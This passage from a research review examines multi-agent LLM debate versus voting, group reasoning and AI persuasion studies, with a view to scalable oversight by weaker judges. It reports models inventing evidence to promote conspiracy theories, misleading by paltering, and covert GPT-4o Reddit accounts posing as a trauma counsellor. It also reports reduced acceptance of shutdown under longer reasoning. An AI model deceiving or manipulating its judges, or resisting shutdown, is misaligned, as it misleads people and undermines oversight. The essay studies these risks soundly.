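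Irrelevant material seems to make the problem worse. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), longer answers were less accurate on two of four question sets and more accurate on the other two when the questions came without irrelevant material. With it, longer answers were less accurate on all four. The effect of longer reasoning also depends on training. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), accuracy collapsed with longer reasoning in an untrained model, but rose to a peak of about 77% in a model rewarded for reasoning well.

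The explanation from group psychology does not easily account for the counting task. Anyone can recognise "two" as the right answer, and the models' own reasoning had included it. A lone reasoner therefore also needs a way to know when to stop. A proof checker provides one, because the work is finished once the proof passes.

### Why discussion might leave the odds unchanged

Researchers often use multi-agent debate, in which several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own before a majority vote. Despite the name, it usually has no judge and no assigned sides. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared it with a vote among five copies of a model that never saw each other's answers. The figures are averages over seven sets of questions, and in the debates every copy read all the others' answers.

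| Model | One copy | Vote, no discussion | Vote after 2 rounds | Vote after 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

Choi and colleagues explain the lack of benefit with a theorem. They treat a copy's belief as a set of weights on the possible answers, and each answer it receives adds weight to that answer. The copy's belief in the right answer is then a martingale, meaning its expected next value equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game.

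Suppose a copy's belief is an urn with two balls for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. The copy answers by drawing a ball at random, so it is right two thirds of the time. It then hears one answer from another copy with an identical urn, and adds a ball of the same kind. Two times in three it hears the right answer, and its belief rises to 3/4. One time in three it hears the wrong answer, and its belief falls to 1/2. On average its belief is

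2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3,

exactly where it started. The same holds for any number of rounds, as long as the copies that each one hears are on average as likely to be right as it is.

Voting does better than discussion because copies of a model that answer separately make independent errors, which the majority can outvote. Discussion makes the copies more alike, so they tend to be right or wrong together and a vote corrects fewer errors. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, estimated that after discussion, 30 copies of a small model gave as much variety as 1.8 independent copies on mathematics and about 1.2 on multiple-choice questions.

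The theorem makes the strong assumption that each copy counts the answers it hears and ignores the reasons given for them. If valid arguments are more convincing than invalid ones, belief in the right answer can rise on average. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that it also rises on average if copies state their confidence, give more weight to confident answers, and tend to be more confident when they are right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) reaches a similar result for models whose training has made them better at criticising what they read. The theorem therefore describes discussion in which arguments have no effect beyond the answers they support, and experiments are needed to find out how often real discussion is like that.

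In some of Choi and colleagues' tests, discussion lowered accuracy. On simple arithmetic, a single copy of Qwen was right 81% of the time and a vote without discussion 99%, but a vote after five rounds of discussion was right only 67% of the time. In another test, they used the answer key to stop any copy from changing its answer once it was right. This raised average accuracy after five rounds from 71% to 83%, so copies had often found the right answer and then abandoned it. Rules that need no answer key, such as keeping an answer that matches the majority, also helped, but on average none of them beat a vote without discussion.

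### Discussions that hurt and discussions that help

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) ran two rounds of discussion in groups of three, using ten combinations of GPT-4o-mini and two weaker models. The table counts how many combinations had a more accurate majority answer after discussion than in a vote without it, and how many had a less accurate one.

| Questions | More accurate | Less accurate |
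|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 0 | 10 |
| General knowledge and problem solving | 3 | 7 |
| School mathematics | 6 | 4 |

Many of the changes were small enough to be chance, but some were large. A group of one Llama and two Mistral models fell from 40% to 28% accuracy on general knowledge, but rose from 61% to 65% on mathematics. Across all the tasks, models switched from right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, especially when no other model agreed with them. Telling them that only correct answers would earn a payoff did not reduce this tendency.

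*DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026) reports a larger failure. Five small models drafted answers to 270 questions. The paper then compared three procedures for choosing among the drafts with a simple baseline, in which GPT-4o read all five and picked the best. The baseline won 82.5% of the time, while the most successful procedure, a structured debate between models defending the drafts, won 13.8%. This is weak evidence against discussion, because GPT-4o also judged which procedure had won and so was mostly agreeing with its own earlier choice. The other two procedures used only ranking or scoring, without discussion.

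In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the best reply to the theorem. They point out that discussion beats a vote only if it corrects more wrong answers than it introduces. Suppose a vote gets 70 of 100 questions right, and at least one model has the right answer on 15 of the other 30. If discussion corrects 6 of those 15, finds the right answer to one question that no model had right, and gets 4 of the original 70 wrong, the group ends up with 73 right answers, a gain of three.

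They then tested whether reasons matter when no answer is given. They took correct and incorrect reasoning of equal length, removed every mention of an answer, and showed it to a model choosing between the same options as before. In all four pairings of model and question set, the model favoured the right answer more after seeing the correct reasoning. This contradicts the assumption behind the martingale, at least for these models. In their full discussions, accuracy was about two points higher after two or three rounds than when the same procedure chose from the opening answers.

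Bertalanič and Fortuna found much less benefit from reading what other models wrote. When they replaced that text with a copy's own earlier answer, or with text about unrelated questions, accuracy stayed within three points of real discussion. Answering again, by itself, raised accuracy by up to 18 points. The studies may disagree because they used different models. Bertalanič and Fortuna mostly used an older Qwen model. Zhao and colleagues found no gain from discussion in a model of that generation, but a lasting gain in its successor.

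### People in groups

The best-known evidence that people reason better together comes from the Wason selection task. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back. Most choose E alone, or E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could. The answer is easy to explain once someone has found it. In a 1998 experiment by Moshman and Geil, 9% of students working alone solved the task, compared with 75% of groups.

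A larger set of online discussions shows a smaller gain. Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026), in *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, analysed 500 text chats in which about three people first answered a version of the task alone and then discussed it. The average score, based on how many cards a person got right, rose from 0.59 to 0.71. People who began with the wrong answer were more likely to end with the right one (27%) than those who began with the right answer were to lose it (20%). In 96 groups, exactly one member started out right, and everyone finished right in only about a third of these groups.

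Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber explain such results by arguing that people evolved to reason mainly to persuade others and to assess others' arguments. They say this makes people lazy and one-sided when producing reasons for their own views, but more demanding when judging someone else's reasons for a different view. If so, a person who reasons alone will mostly collect support for a first impression, while members of a group who disagree but want the right answer can correct each other.

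The account depends on people assessing opposing arguments reasonably well, and Lord, Ross and Lepper cast doubt on that in 1979. They gave 48 students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it, summaries of two studies with opposite findings. Each side found the study that supported its view more convincing, and both sides reported more extreme views afterwards. However, the students were judging for themselves how their views had changed, and later researchers who measured attitudes before and after often found no such shift.

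Discussion moves groups of like-minded people further from groups that hold the opposite view. In a 2005 experiment in Colorado, about 60 people from a liberal city and a conservative one discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in ten groups of like-minded people. The liberal groups generally became more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative. This can happen even when everyone argues in good faith, because members who lean the same way mostly know arguments for their own side, so everyone hears new reasons to believe what they already believed. Mercier and Sperber would expect this result, since the groups lacked the disagreement that their account requires. Tak and colleagues also cite earlier research finding that seeing what others think can make people more confident without making them more accurate.

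### Recognising the right answer

If groups converge on the truth only where members can recognise it, a correct member should hold out against a wrong majority more often in mathematics than in other subjects. Bertalanič and Fortuna measured how often this happens in groups of ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B.

| Questions | Right copies that adopted a wrong majority's answer | Wrong copies that adopted a right majority's answer |
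|---|---|---|
| Hard multiple-choice | 60% | 89% |
| Hard mathematics | 24% | 79% |

In mathematics, a correct majority was more than three times as persuasive as a wrong one, but on multiple-choice questions it was only one and a half times as persuasive. The multiple-choice questions also included some mathematics and logic, so the format may account for part of the difference. But the three tasks in the experiments by Wynn and colleagues also fall in the order the explanation predicts, from common sense to mathematics.

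Discussions should drift more on open-ended tasks, and *Stay Focused* (Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2025) found that they do. Three copies of a Llama model discussed each task for seven turns. On summaries, paraphrases and translations, 54–70% of discussions ended with a worse score than after the first turn, and 13–38% ended with a better one. On reasoning and knowledge questions, 5–9% ended worse and 4–8% better. The scores for written work measure similarity to a reference text, so a harmless rewording can lower them, and the copies often made small wording changes. Even so, the extra turns brought no overall gain on the reasoning and knowledge questions, which have one right answer.

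Whether an answer is recognisable also depends on who is judging it. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) finds that each model gives in to a group most often on the tasks that are hardest for models in general. Models that could reliably solve the tasks gave in about 10% of the time. People gave in 32% of the time in Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment, in which they compared the lengths of lines while everyone else gave the same wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues found that groups built from a small OLMo model lost accuracy through discussion on competition mathematics, even though some members had right answers that the vote had missed. This is consistent with Laughlin and Ellis's conditions, which require the members who are wrong to know enough to follow the demonstration. This requirement is a serious restriction for scalable oversight, because the weaker supervisor is by definition the one least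 able to recognise the answer.

But models sometimes abandon a demonstrable answer even when their whole group starts with it. In 543 of the groups that Tak and colleagues ran on the card task, all three models began with the right answer, and in 35% of these groups at least one model had abandoned it by the end. When a question has no demonstrable answer, reasoning doesn't always follow its starting bias either. Gema and colleagues asked models whether they would accept being switched off, a question with no answer key. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its responses that accepted this fell from 60% to 47%, against its initial leaning. OpenAI's o3 moved slightly further toward its initial leaning, from 72% to 76%.

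The explanation therefore works better for groups than for a model reasoning alone. A group member who recognises the right answer can keep it and explain it to the others, whereas a lone model can reach the right answer and then replace it with a wrong one as it continues reasoning.

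## Whether persuasion favours true claims

True claims were easier to defend than false ones in Khan and colleagues' debates, but each side had an opponent and a tool checked the quotations. In persuasion studies, one AI model usually talks to one person, with nobody arguing the other side and no easy way for the person to check what the model writes. If true claims still persuade better in that setting, people must be able to tell good arguments from bad ones on their own.

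Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, gives a reason to expect truth to have some advantage. The easiest way to convince people that an action is in their interest is to choose one that really is, because true evidence will then support it. But this applies to a persuader who is free to choose what to recommend. A dishonest debater has to defend a particular false answer, and most of the good evidence will be against it, which matters only if the listener notices.

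### One model arguing both sides

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) is the best-known evidence that AI can persuade people of the truth. People who believed a conspiracy theory explained why, and GPT-4 Turbo answered with evidence against their particular reasons. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

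The journal *Science* later issued an expression of concern about the study, citing inconsistent screening of participants and stray rows in the public dataset (Phelan, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*). In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data on 2,044 people, which again showed a reduction of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people and found the effect in most versions.

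The finding therefore looks sound, but it can't show that persuasion favours true claims, because the model argued only against the theories. It might have been just as persuasive arguing for them.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, made the missing comparison in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. People named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true from 0 to 100. Only those who answered between 25 and 75 took part. A model was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory in a written conversation. Its instructions allowed it to invent evidence, except in the third experiment. Automated fact-checking classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so a model arguing against a theory was nearly always arguing for the true position.

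| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | False claims when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
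| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

When models were free to lie, neither side had a consistent advantage. In the first experiment, participants' belief in the conspiracy theory began at about 55 on average. It ended at about 43 among those who heard the case against the theory and in the high 60s among those who heard the case for it. In the first two experiments, participants also rated the arguments for the theory as stronger and said they had learned more from them.

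This is good evidence that people in such conversations don't reliably reject false claims. It is weaker evidence about false claims in general, because participants chose theories they already found somewhat credible. A model would probably have been less persuasive if it had to defend a randomly chosen falsehood.

The averages also do not show that large shifts in belief were more common when the model argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points towards the model's side, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The later experiment with newer models showed the same pattern. This difference would help a debate protocol that uses the judge's confidence. It matters less if the judge only picks a winner, since moving from 45 to 55 changes the verdict just as moving from 30 to 70 does.

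### Corrections and accurate claims

After the conversations in favour of a theory, the researchers told participants that the model might have used false information. A new copy of GPT-4o then read the transcript and rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. With standard GPT-4o, it fell by 15.4 points and again ended lower than it had started.

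This is the closest these experiments come to a debate, and the result is encouraging. If the two sides' arguments had cancelled out, people would have ended roughly where they began. But the honest side had advantages that a debater wouldn't have. It spoke last, whereas a dishonest debater would have replied to the correction. It was also given the first model's instructions, and the researchers had already warned participants about the deception.

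Instructing the model to use only accurate claims cut the rise in belief by about two thirds but barely weakened its arguments against the theories. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was told to promote a theory, it didn't, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, which accounts for part of the smaller rise. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was about 64% of the standard model's.

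A model can therefore mislead people without stating anything false, by emphasising suggestive facts, leaving out their context, or placing two true statements side by side so that they imply a false conclusion. Psychologists call this paltering. Even without the accuracy instruction, belief rose by 10 to 12 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. The hand-picked hotel reviews worked the same way, and an opponent is the remedy here too.

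The accuracy instruction doesn't solve the oversight problem by itself, because it works only on a model that obeys it. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had no such instruction, tried to promote the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was asked to. It argued against the theory in most of the others, so belief fell by 14 points on average. This is reassuring about GPT-5.2's honesty, but it doesn't show how well listeners judge what they are told, and debate has to work even when one side tries to deceive. Experimenters can enforce part of the accuracy instruction themselves, for example by using a tool to verify quotations, but no such tool exists for most claims about a research plan.

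### More claims and less accuracy

Inventing more evidence did not clearly make the models more persuasive. When promoting a theory, Claude persuaded people at least as much as Gemini did, although the proportion of its claims that were false was less than half of Gemini's. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examined what makes a model persuasive. The study, later published in *Science*, covered 76,977 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues.

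The researchers compared eight instructions for how to persuade, including telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, and providing facts and evidence. Providing facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Across the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point.

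But accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025), told to provide information instead of using another strategy | Higher | 78% to 62% |
| GPT-4o, version of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Open models, with a reward model choosing the most persuasive of at least 12 replies | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |

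The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training. Such a system would make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The average set-up made 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. That is an increase from about one inaccurate claim per conversation to between six and seven.

The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of producing so many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. They also found no link between inaccurate claims and greater persuasion once they controlled for the total number of claims. Inaccuracy didn't make the claims less persuasive either.

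The reward model in the last row of the table comes closest here to training on a judge's verdicts. It was trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind, with no reward for accuracy and no opponent to punish errors. Accuracy fell only slightly, but the model was applied with little optimisation pressure.

### Models against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether skilled people could be as persuasive as the models. They ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who didn't know whether their partner was a person or an AI. In the first three experiments, the persuaders argued for positions on British policy.

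| Human persuaders | Shift in attitudes they achieved | Models' lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had voted on which issues to use and spent about eight paid hours researching them. In the second experiment, 43 of them returned after eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. They made 54% more checkable claims than before, but any gain in persuasiveness was too small to detect, and the models still led by 4.1 points.

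The lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held the models to a similar message length and speed. An unrestricted model wrote 294 words per message and replied almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. With the limits in place, the difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of about 1.7 either way, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

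Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims they made accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Listeners seemed hardly able to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, since the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether listeners felt that the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05).

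Together, these results are strong evidence that the volume of information matters, but they don't fully isolate its effect, because the restriction changed speed, length and the number of claims at once. The 89% also comes from comparing group averages, which usually gives a tighter fit than comparing individual conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open why volume works. Each claim may persuade a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular listener, or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Only the last would be a clear error of judgement, but a dishonest debater could exploit all three.

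### What this implies for limits on length

These findings support the 2018 preference for short statements. People too appear to be swayed by the amount of argument, the weakness that led Kenton and colleagues to set word limits in training. Two equally fast debaters can together overwhelm the judge, even if neither can overwhelm the other.

The studies don't show that a limit would make people's verdicts more accurate, because most of the policy questions had no agreed right answer. Since a limit weakens persuasion on both sides, it would improve accuracy only if it weakened the honest case less than the dishonest one. Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, is a reason to doubt that it would, because the honest side may need many words to restore the context that the other side left out.

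A word limit also addresses only part of the cause. When Hackenburg and colleagues considered the number of claims and the number of words together, claims were more strongly linked to persuasion. Their figures imply that models under a word limit made roughly one checkable claim every 30 words, compared with one every 50 for unrestricted models. Limiting the number of separate claims in each statement would address the problem more directly and give an opponent a fair chance to answer every claim, but none of these studies tested such a rule.

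### Little sign of it outside studies

After the American midterm elections of November 2026, Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects of AI persuasion and found almost none, which may be surprising if models out-persuade champion debaters. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, yet polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from 1.7% of them, and only 10–20% of those who replied, or two or three in every thousand voters texted, stayed engaged for an hour or more. OpenAI's first report on covert influence campaigns described five operations, none of which had gained a real audience.

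The polling evidence is weak, because many things move an election and an advertisement is not a conversation. The reply rate is more informative, since it suggests that the obstacle is attention. According to Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a news feature in *Science*, only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Simon cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs between $48 and $75 with a language model, against $100 by traditional methods. The saving is modest even though the arguments cost almost nothing, because campaigns still have to pay to reach people.

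Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments, and places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional persuader. Linch objects that the 2026 study's test of real behaviour involved very little money, since people were deciding how much of a £1 bonus to give to charity. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers by 6.6 pence, but people may decide differently about larger sums.

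A case that Linch describes supports the attention explanation. Researchers from Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on a Reddit forum where users post opinions and invite others to change their minds, so readers had already decided to pay attention. The accounts did better than about 98% of human users. They also used false identities, including that of a trauma counsellor.

The effects of persuasion also fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, most of them about ten months after their conversations on policy. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

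Neither explanation is very reassuring for oversight. Judges in scalable oversight are more like the participants in these experiments than like voters ignoring a text message. Developers pay them to read the arguments, which guarantees their attention, and they record their verdicts straight away, before any effect can fade.

### How far this applies to debate

The most important difference is that the persuaders had no opponent. The corrections suggest that this makes falsehood look stronger than it would be in a debate. The lack of an opponent also matches the debate experiments in which a single consultant changed people's opinions without making them more accurate.

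Listeners could have supplied the missing objections themselves, but they may be less inclined to do so with an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed questions such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. A language model wrote all the replies, but some people believed they were talking to another person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they thought an AI's position was fixed and not worth trying to change. If judges do the same, they will depend even more on the opposing debater to raise objections.

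Participants also had nothing to gain by being right. Judges who earn money for correct verdicts might read more sceptically, which would again favour debate. The last experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues gives some indirect support for this. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote a social media post about their theory and said how likely they would be to share it. The proportion who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points after they heard the case against it, but rose by less than nine points with any of the models after they heard the case for it, even though private belief had moved about as far in both directions. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful when their reputation is at stake. However, nobody published anything, and people who are more careful about what they post may not be better at judging what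 is true.

Other differences may lead these studies to overstate how well debate would work. On famous conspiracy theories, the honest side could draw on years of published rebuttals, whereas a debater criticising a new research plan would have to find the flaw itself. Debate training would also optimise much harder for persuasion than these studies did. An opponent would discourage inaccurate claims only if it could refute them in a way the judge understood.

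The listener's knowledge also mattered in the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues. The models' lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. Supervisors in scalable oversight will be closer to the first group, though the models' lead was substantial in the second group too.
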